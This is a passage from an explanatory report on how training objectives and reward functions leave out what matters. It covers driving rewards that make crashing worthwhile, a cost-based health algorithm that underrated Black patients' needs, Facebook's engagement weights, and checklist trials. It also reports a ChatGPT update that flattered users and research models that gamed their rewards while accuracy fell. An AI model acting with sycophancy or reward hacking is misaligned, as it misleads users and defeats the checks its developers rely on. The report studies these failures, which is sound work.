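| City driving (CIRL, 2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving with a motion planner (2020) | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive, 2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
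| Crossing a junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the CARLA function, half a kilometre of progress adds 500 points, while total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002. A damage penalty a million times larger would still be only 20 points, so driving that far and crashing would score far more than staying parked.

All of these functions score a safe arrival above a crash, so a system that can drive safely scores higher by doing so. The fault matters when the system cannot drive safely and should stay where it is. The CARLA function would give a car a higher score for setting off and crashing halfway than for staying parked.

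Of the seven functions that failed this check, all except the one for the racing game included a penalty for collisions. The audit's most striking result is therefore mainly about wrong weights, and these designers would have learned nothing new from a reminder to consider collisions.

### One crash for every five crossings

A reward function can correctly rank a safe arrival above staying parked, and staying parked above a crash, yet still make dangerous driving worthwhile. The indifference-point check finds the ratio of crashes to safe arrivals at which driving scores the same, on average, as staying parked.

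The junction-crossing function that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 subtracts 0.01 points for every 0.2-second step, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes four seconds, and used the task's 20-second time limit for a car that never moves.

| Trip | Steps | Points for time | Other points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
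| Crashes halfway | 10 | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Never moves | 100 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Arrives safely | 20 | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |

If p is the share of attempts that end safely, driving scores the same as staying still when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. Put another way, each safe crossing scores 1.8 points more than staying still and each crash scores 9.1 points less, so five safe crossings roughly make up for one crash. A car that crashed slightly less often than that would score higher by driving than by staying put. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, this amounts to one crash for every 110 metres of driving.

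The LeTS-Drive function is the strictest of the nine, with a break-even point of about 25 safe trips per crash, or one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues compared this with their estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash about 2,000 times less often, which implies roughly 2,000 km per crash. The estimate assumes that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so sober drivers of the same age would travel about 75,000 km per crash.

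The junction-crossing function would need a collision penalty large enough to cancel out 100,000 safe crossings before it required even the drunk teenagers' record. Each safe crossing is worth 1.8 points, so the penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

These figures depend on the assumptions. In a harder version of the junction task, the time limit is 60 seconds, so a car that never moves scores −3 and fewer than two safe crossings offset a crash. If a parked car scored zero because it had never entered the task, it would take about 13 crossings. The human figures are averages over all kinds of road, and junctions are probably more dangerous than most stretches. These effects are far too small to explain a gap of several thousandfold.

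Very large penalties can keep a system from learning to drive. If it still crashes often, it may learn that the best policy is never to move, and then it gets no practice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better-trained driver, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. They also warn about clipping, which limits each reward to a fixed range. If the training software limits rewards to between −1 and 1, a collision penalty of a million counts no more than a one-point bonus for arriving.

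Designers also need a basis for choosing the proper value. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every attribute in money, so the terms can be added without separate weights. For deaths, a designer could use the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks. The US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million in 2020. Other attributes, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late, have no official figure.

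### Would the checks have helped the designers?

Some newer reward functions have similar features. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained two driving networks that earned 2 points for reaching a goal. A collision lost 0.5 points in a simple version of the reward and 3 in a complex one. If each collision is penalised once and a parked car scores zero, one completed trip offsets four crashes in the simple version, and three trips offset two crashes in the complex version, ignoring its smaller terms. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards speed and penalises distance from the lane's centre, which Knox and colleagues would probably classify as reward shaping.

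Two examples are too few to show how common these problems are now, but *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also calls poorly designed rewards pervasive. It adds that studies seldom analyse how a reward function affects traffic as a whole, so they rarely examine its effects on other road users.

These findings do not show that designers who had the eight checks would have written better functions. Knox and colleagues think that designers in the work they reviewed used low collision penalties and reward shaping partly to make learning easier. If so, some of them knowingly set safety aside to make training easier. A reminder would not change that decision, although the decision might be harder to defend after somebody had calculated that it allowed one crash for every five crossings.

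*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards other than the eight checks, but considered them difficult to apply by hand. For example, it calls checking whether a function unintentionally encourages undesired behaviour impractical in a domain as complex as driving. The criticism is fair for the search for loopholes, since nobody can list every undesired behaviour. It applies less to preference orderings, where comparing two trips with some arithmetic was enough to reveal flaws in seven functions.

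No published trial appears to have compared designers who were given the eight checks with designers who were not. The closest thing to a user test is an 11-person trial of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues based on comparing preference orderings. A designer using the original check must think of trips to compare and decide which is better, but the practitioners in that trial did not have to do either. Shi and Knox later turned to building reward functions from stated objectives.

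Knox and colleagues also devised the checks they applied, which leaves room for bias where the results depend on judgement. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as reward shaping is subjective, and report no measure of agreement between independent raters. The preference orderings and indifference points are less open to bias because the paper prints its assumptions and calculations, so others can repeat them. Repeating them reveals an error in the LeTS-Drive figures. The paper gives the crash a total of −515.71, but its own formula gives about −2,342. The final estimate of one crash per kilometre matches the correct total.

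The audit doesn't show what commercial cars optimise, because a reward function in a research paper usually demonstrates a method in a simulator, and a company's car may use a different one or have separate safety rules. Knox and colleagues also looked at some official performance measures, including California's required reports of miles driven per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Each measure covered only two of the eight attributes on their list, distance and one kind of undesirable event. These measures are not training objectives, but a company that tuned its cars to improve them could neglect the other six attributes.

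### Auditing the values in research papers

A different kind of audit looks at what researchers present as worth achieving. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and recorded every quality presented as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work and added other values as they found them.

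They identified 59 values in all. These were the most common:

| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation to new data or tasks | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

None of the 100 papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight did not mention any need in society that the work might serve, and only four made a rigorous case that it served one. Ninety-eight did not mention any possible negative effects, one mentioned the possibility, and one discussed it.

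To check their consistency, the researchers had two people code 40% of the papers. The pairs agreed on 87% of decisions about individual sentences. Their agreement on which values each paper contained was moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The ranking of the most common values was more reliable, so the broad pattern is safer to rely on than the exact percentages.

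The qualities a paper praises are only indirect evidence about its training objective. A paper on a faster optimisation method may have no particular users to discuss, and a paper that never mentions justice may still use a suitable loss function. The most relevant finding is that the papers consistently measured performance as average correctness, with equal weight for every prediction, and did not discuss that choice. Under this measure, a model could get every prediction wrong for a group that makes up 2% of the data and still score 98%.

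Later audits have covered more papers or different material. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) used word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Fields such as computer vision again emphasised performance, generalisation and novelty. In the AI-related fields, mentions of seven of the ten values increased over the decade, perhaps partly because researchers had begun to advertise their work more explicitly. Birhane and colleagues had warned that keyword searches favour values that are easy to spot and miss subtler ones, so this method is poorly suited to showing that a value is absent.

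*Value Imprint* (2024) comes closer to auditing a training objective, because it examined data that developers use to define a good answer. The dataset, released by the AI company Anthropic, records which of two chatbot responses people preferred. In a sample of 6,501 preferences annotated by the researchers, 37% mainly reflected information seeking, 31% wisdom or knowledge, and 3% justice and the rights of people and animals. A small share is not necessarily an omission, since most people ask chatbots for information. But if the rest of the dataset is similar, a model trained on it gets relatively few examples of what people prefer when rights are at stake.

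In the most recent audit in this line, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) revised their checklist because the original would have missed two gaps. They had drawn up questions from philosophy, sociology and anthropology to apply to 94 papers about aligning AI with human values, and had assumed that such papers would discuss what human values are. On a first reading they found that few did, so they added a question about whether the paper defined values at all. Most of the 94 did not, and relied heavily on people's preferences instead. The researchers also noticed that many papers used language models in place of human judges, so they added a question about whether anyone had consulted actual people.

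## Deployed systems whose objectives left something out

An audit of research papers can show what a reward function favours, but not how such an objective affects people once an organisation uses it. For a few deployed systems, enough is public to trace an omission from the choice of objective to the resulting harm and the fix. Three well-documented examples are an American algorithm for selecting patients, Facebook's ranking of posts, and a 2025 update to ChatGPT.

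### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so they use software to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, and included the software's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health. Outside researchers rarely get all of these because such software is usually proprietary.

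The software's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it was trained to use one year's insurance claims to predict the total cost of a patient's care the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Sicker patients cost more on average, which made cost a plausible proxy for need, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers such as transport and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. At the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic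 conditions and White patients 3.8.

To estimate how many Black patients this kept out of the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure is a benchmark, and no working algorithm achieved it. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which a real model has to predict in advance. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

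| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

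The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of this. Among patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random from patients with similar scores. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal risk scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the rest of the model the same, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The researchers and the manufacturer hoped to include such improvements in a future version. The 84% reduction comes from a test on the manufacturer's data, and the paper does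 not report results for patients selected by a repaired product.

### Facebook's points for comments and reactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced a change to News Feed, the personalised stream of posts that users see when they open the site. The aim, according to *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018), was to make it "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on leaked documents, reported that Facebook also had a less public motive, which was its worry that users were commenting and posting less.

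Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. An internal system gave points for each interaction and multiplied them according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

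Before multipliers, an argument with ten substantial comments therefore earned 300 points, three times as many as a family photo with 100 likes. The points assigned to each type of response are weights in a ranking formula, which Facebook's software applied to its predictions of how people would respond to a post. They are not part of the loss used to train the models that made those predictions, but they raise the same problem as weights in a training objective because they determine what the whole system optimizes for.

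The formula measured how much people interacted, but not whether the interaction was friendly or the post was true. According to KEYT, a local American broadcaster, Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about "what feedback they find meaningful to give and to receive". The question concerned people's experience as authors and commenters, so it would not necessarily reveal how they felt about reading other people's arguments.

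Facebook had introduced five emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry"), and from 2017 each counted as much as five likes. The "angry" reaction caused particular trouble. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to press coverage that singled out the extra weight on anger, because all five reactions received it. The objection is fair. Facebook's formula did not distinguish anger from love, but the company had not decided to reward anger. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, even encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, which led the software to show them more of the same.

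Facebook received early warnings from employees, users and a publisher. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation, quotes an employee who wrote that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague who replied, "It's possible." In surveys in the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had declined. That autumn the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained that its most divisive posts were spreading furthest, although he had a financial interest in the ranking. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that attracted angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news.

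Publishers and politicians also began optimising for MSI, changing what they posted as they learned what the formula rewarded. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80% because of Facebook's algorithm change, though a party may have reasons to blame Facebook for its tone. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) covers an outside study which found that shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties, but the researchers said it was difficult to be sure of the cause. Neither finding measures how much harm the formula did overall. A Facebook spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

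Facebook employees proposed repairs well before the company adopted them. In 2019 they suggested counting the reactions linked to toxic content as no more than a like, or as nothing, and the company dropped the idea at the last minute. It changed the weights gradually:

| Date | Angry reaction, in likes | Love and sad reactions, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
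| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

The company's data scientists said that after the last change, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for these improvements.

It makes sense that the change reduced activity so little. In a 2020 document, Facebook counted 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied only about 2% of the points from these three sources. They would have had little effect on a site-wide average, although they mattered a great deal for the posts that attracted them.

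Another repair, weakening a boost called "downstream MSI," met more resistance. The boost raised a post's score if the software predicted that people would comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing the boost cut false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for posts about civic matters and health. When an employee proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing but, by her account, said "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

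This shows how an incomplete objective can be hard to fix when it is also used to judge proposed fixes. The staff had proposed the change because MSI left something important out, but management judged the proposal partly by whether it lowered MSI. The software that recognised civic posts missed many of them in high-risk countries, so a leaked Facebook plan called for applying the change to all content. That plan also listed MSI among the measures for evaluating the result.

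As a separate penalty, Facebook halved the scores of posts that its software judged harmful. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that some scored as much as a billion. Such a post stayed at the top of the feed even after its score was halved, so the penalty had no practical effect on the posts that were spreading most.

### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

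On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

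OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's responses with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users.

The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

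OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The flattering answer gets the higher total score once the primary signal's weight falls below two-thirds. The primary signal still scores the candid answer higher by the same margin, so anyone testing that signal alone would find nothing wrong. Because the objective had no separate term for sycophancy, the protection against it was only a side effect of a signal with a broader purpose.

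Before launch, the model's results on OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Expert testers were less satisfied. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly name sycophancy. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI decided to launch because users had reacted positively, and later called this "the wrong call".

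The user trial was unlikely to settle the matter, since people tend to like flattery at first. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The trial and the new reward signal had the same weakness because both relied on users' immediate reactions. An independent check would have needed different evidence, such as whether users were still glad of the advice a month later.

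Neither statement measures the harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, but the faulty version was in use for only a few days, and the company did not estimate how many people acted on bad advice.

Restoring the old model removed the immediate problem. For later releases, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and let problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. These are mostly changes to how models are reviewed before launch. OpenAI promised only in general terms to refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy, and it did not report in either statement whether this worked.

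### Would a checklist question have exposed the gap?

In the health-care case, the designers had considered need, since the software's purpose was to find patients with complex needs. They also had data that could have measured need better, because the insurance claims included diagnoses. They seem to have missed that cost understates need for Black patients in particular. The omission was therefore probably an oversight, and the manufacturer's willingness to repeat the analysis and work on a repair fits this. But its internal discussions are not public, so somebody may have raised the problem and been overruled.

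Two common fairness checks would have missed the problem. The first is whether the model uses race, which it did not. The second is whether its predictions are equally accurate for different groups. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995, so by this standard the model treated them almost equally. Neither check tests whether the label itself is biased, and the label was the source of the bias.

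*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, published in 2022, includes a better question: "Is the prediction target an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs?" It gives the cost algorithm as its example, so it cannot show that people would have thought of the question beforehand. A developer might also have answered yes in good faith, because cost and need were highly correlated and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to measure accuracy when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms.

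A more demanding version would require the developer to name an alternative label and compare who is selected under each. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a statistical test that can identify the least biased of several labels for these patients from only 1,024 records. Such a test would have taken little effort, but someone still has to propose the labels.

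Facebook would have learned nothing new from a checklist question about abuse of its new reactions. An employee had already raised the danger without being asked, and by 2019 data scientists had measured it. From then on, at the latest, the company was knowingly leaving it out. The motives were not all commercial. Some staff argued that anger can be essential to protests against corrupt governments, and one later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won by declining to treat emotions differently. A rule about what happens after a warning might have helped, for example one requiring someone to test the proposed change and explain in writing any decision to reject it.

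A checklist was most likely to have helped with GPT-4o, because OpenAI already had something close to a master list. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But the launch process included no evaluation for sycophancy, apparently because nobody had brought the existing research into it. A reviewer could have found the gap without special foresight by checking which evaluation covered each instruction in the Model Spec.

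Even so, finding the gap might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI already had some evaluations of hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases. It might have treated a poor sycophancy score the same way, and it had overruled its testers' doubts once. Its decision to let behavioural problems block a launch may therefore matter more than the new evaluation.

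### Cases from 2026

More recent accounts describe faulty rewards in language models, but few concern a missing consideration in a deployed product. The best known is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and similar creatures. A reward signal used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which makes such mentions nearly 80 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others. The habit then spread to the model's other styles through later training.

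OpenAI removed the signal and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing that model in Codex, the company's coding tool. In use, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than its predecessor had. A list of considerations would probably not have prevented this, because the fault was an accidental preference in the reward rather than a forgotten aim. The case does show that a review can find a problem after the easiest time to fix it has passed.

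*R$^2$PO* (2026) describes a clearer omission, in a research model. The training reward checked that the model had put the required markers around its reasoning and its answer. The final evaluation script also required each marker to appear only once, but the reward omitted this condition. Late in training, the model began to produce extra blocks of reasoning, which failed the evaluation. Comparing the reward with the evaluation script line by line would have exposed the gap before training, because both were already written down.

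*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a language model whose reward included the main consideration, correct answers, as well as other desirable behaviour. Correctness was the hardest part to earn, so the model learned to collect the other points. Its accuracy on questions kept out of training fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while its reward held up.

The developers of these two models found the faults by measuring performance separately from the reward. Neither case involved a review that delayed a commercial product's release over a missing consideration. Such reviews may well happen, but detailed public accounts of them are hard to find.

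### Hindsight and missing cases

Once a failure is public, it is easy to write the question that would have caught it. It is much harder to know whether anyone would have written that question beforehand, or noticed it among a hundred others. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs, yet companies, non-profit hospitals and government agencies all used cost as a label. Evidently, this fact either did not occur to the people choosing what to predict or did not seem important enough to change their choice.

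Later explanations can also make claims about what people knew without evidence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that the data scientists may not have realised how unequal access would affect a cost-based proxy, that ethics teams may have lacked the knowledge to audit it, and that doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect poor access to care. All three are plausible, but the 2019 study did not examine what any of these people knew. The paper's argument implies a need for training, which would do little if the real reason for using cost data was convenience.

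A fairer test would give reviewers the documents from before each failure and hide the outcome. It would also include comparable projects that turned out well. Researchers could then count how often a checklist led reviewers to the real omission and how often it led them to worry about something harmless. False alarms matter because a team that gets twenty of them from a checklist will probably stop taking it seriously.

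Publicly known cases are also an unusual selection. The cost algorithm came to light because researchers obtained data that companies normally keep private. Facebook's debates became public because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to Congress. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin (2022) published 37 of those documents but left out two parts of a series explaining MSI because they contained sensitive information. Leaked files may also make overruling look more common than it is, because they include memos from employees who objected but no record of considerations that nobody thought of.

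Flattery in ChatGPT was visible to anyone who used it. An omission that slightly worsens decisions for a small group could continue for years unless someone compares results across groups, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Nobody has a reason to look for an omission that does no harm. The public cases therefore cannot show what share of omissions are serious.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for publishing unexpected or concerning model behaviour, along with six reports from the previous six months. This should reveal cases that no outsider would have discovered, but the company still decides which ones qualify. Because the framework starts from a model's behaviour, it also misses cases where a team reads a checklist, adds a missing term before training and ends up with an ordinary, well-behaved model. Public cases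 may therefore leave out both the successes and the failures of checklists.

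## Trials of checklists and prompts with machine-learning teams

Unlike public failures, trials can show how often a checklist helps, if researchers give it to some developers and not to others. Researchers can measure whether the checklist leads developers to list more considerations, or more important ones, whether they change the training objective as a result, and whether the system they train treats people better. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. In the Hungry-Thirsty task, all the participants knew exactly what mattered, and about half still wrote rewards that failed.

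### A datasheet for a set of faces

A datasheet is a document describing a dataset's contents, how its makers collected it and what people should use it for. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed the format because machine learning had no standard way to document data. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems.

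The 23 participants worked with training data or were learning to, and had 3.5 years of experience on average. Each received a brief from a fictional chain of jewellery shops that wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, recognise repeat thieves and eventually predict suspicious behaviour. They also received 171 photographs, which Boyd had chosen to be unrepresentative. About 89% showed people who appeared to be white, and 71% showed men. The engineers had about 25 minutes to work out whether and how to use the photographs, and thought aloud as they worked.

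Boyd randomly chose 11 of the engineers to receive a datasheet as well. According to the datasheet, the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and the people shown had not necessarily agreed to publication. In an interview afterwards, Boyd first asked neutral questions about the engineers' plans and only later asked about ethical or legal issues.

| First mention of an ethical issue | With datasheet (11) | Without (12) |
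|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The difference is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. If the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap this large in its favour about 15% of the time. Boyd also classified the engineers' remarks from recordings that showed who had the datasheet. The sessions took place in July 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were already on many people's minds.

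Ten of the 11 engineers read at least part of the datasheet, although nobody had told them to. Four mentioned their first ethical issue while reading it. One had been joking that most of the document was irrelevant, then read that nobody had analysed the effects on the people photographed, and said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

The direct question was at least as effective. Eight engineers had mentioned no ethical issue before Boyd asked about ethics, and seven of them then named one. Boyd suggests that some may have noticed a problem earlier but thought it was not part of the task. If so, the datasheet may have worked partly because engineers learned from it that such concerns were relevant, which a manager could tell them in a sentence. Naming one issue is easy, though, and the question would not necessarily have produced a full list.

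Noticing a problem did not settle what to do about it. When Boyd asked how they would deal with the unrepresentative photographs, the engineers had different mixtures in mind, and a few named more than one:

| What the mixture of faces should achieve | Engineers |
|---|---|
| Match the shops' locations or customers | 4 |
| Include every group equally | 4 |
| Match the US population | 2 |
| Give similar accuracy for each group | 2 |
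| Match the population of criminals | 1 |

This is a choice about the training objective. Training usually reduces the average error over all examples, so a group's share of the photographs determines how much errors on that group count. Engineers who had recognised the same omission would therefore have trained different systems.

They also disagreed about how much false alarms matter. One engineer with a datasheet would accept more false alarms, reasoning that failing to recognise a thief would cost the shop more. Another, without a datasheet, feared that a false alarm could bring the police and put an innocent customer's life at risk. A description of the photographs does not determine how to weigh the two errors.

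Four engineers, all of whom had the datasheet, considered finding another dataset. This was the closest the trial came to measuring a changed objective, but most of these plans came up in the interview, and nobody trained a model.

### Harms suggested by crowds and language models

An engineer may infer a problem from the facts in a datasheet, but other tools suggest problems directly. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes one such tool for teams that have to assess the impact of a planned AI system.

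The tool turns a description of the system into a grid. Each row is a group of people, such as job applicants or their families, and each column is a way the system could go wrong, such as rejecting a qualified applicant. Each cell contains a short unfinished story about how someone in that group might suffer. Crowd workers and GPT-3, an early large language model, then write the endings.

This produced 4,113 endings across five imagined systems, and the researchers judged only 7% of them meaningless. For software that monitors employees' emails, the crowd and GPT-3 together produced an average of 19.2 kinds of harm for each group of people, compared with 13.7 from the crowd alone and 14.1 from GPT-3 alone. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using both sources, but the combined figure comes from twice as many endings, so collecting twice as many from either source alone might also have raised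 the number.

Nine specialists in responsible AI then tried the results, first thinking of harms on their own and then browsing the tool's suggested harms. All nine found sensible ones that they believed they would otherwise have missed. One had forgotten the stress on human content moderators and said, "I should have thought about them."

This has the same weakness as ticking items on a master list, because it is easier to agree with a sensible suggestion than to say whether one would have thought of it. The study had no comparison group that spent the same time with a blank page, and the specialists were not building the systems they assessed. One specialist suggested a use relevant to training objectives. The tool could show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm, which would help developers decide which errors to reduce first.

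Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested a tool called Farsight in a randomised comparison involving 42 people at Google who had written prompts for language models. Farsight works inside the program where users write prompts. It displays news about related AI failures and uses a language model to suggest uses of the application being built, people it might affect and ways it might harm them. In the full version, users can expand and edit these suggestions in a branching diagram. Farsight Lite omits the diagram.

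Each participant spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser, without help. They then used one of three tools for up to 25 minutes to consider software that detects toxic text, and spent ten minutes on an article summariser, again without help. Fourteen people used Farsight, 14 used Farsight Lite, and 14 used a document that combined Microsoft's questions for modelling harm with definitions of 20 categories of harm.

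Working without help, people listed an average of 2.42 more harms after using Farsight than before. The average increase was 3.00 with Farsight Lite, while people who used the document with questions and categories listed 0.14 fewer harms than before. The paper's discussion describes the full version as more effective than Farsight Lite on every measure, but Farsight Lite did slightly better on this one.

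The researchers tested whether each group's change differed from zero, which is weaker evidence than comparing the groups directly. They suspect the document tired some people, because three who used it listed fewer harms afterwards. The result still fits the decision experiments, in which headings lengthened people's lists without reducing the number of objectives they missed.

Twenty-eight participants later used a second tool to list possible harms from a mathematics tutor. With either version of Farsight, their final lists had about four more harms than with the document. This difference partly reflects the language model's suggestions, which participants could add to their lists if they agreed with them. The increase in harms listed without help is better evidence that people had learned something, although the researchers measured it only minutes later.

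It is less clear whether the additional harms were important. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI, four of whom had co-written the paper, scored all 989 harms for likelihood and severity. No tool reliably changed the average scores. But the raters barely agreed, at 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, one participant had written that a faulty summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this harm at 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. Because the ratings were so inconsistent, the study could have missed a real improvement or decline.

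There is better evidence that participants changed how they searched for harms. At first, most started from technical faults, such as a model inventing facts. After using any of the three tools, more of them started from who would use the application and for what. Those who had used the full version of Farsight were especially likely to also consider people who never use the application, and harms that lead to further harms. A designer of a route planner who made the same shift would be more likely to think of pedestrians.

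*RiskLens* (2026) discusses AHA! and Farsight alongside similar tools, including BLIP, which collects reports of undesirable consequences from online articles. It concludes that such tools have established the value of combining real cases with reflection. Farsight's results only partly support this, because participants rated its panel of news stories lower than its other features, and some found the stories irrelevant to what they were building.

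### Impact assessments in a classroom

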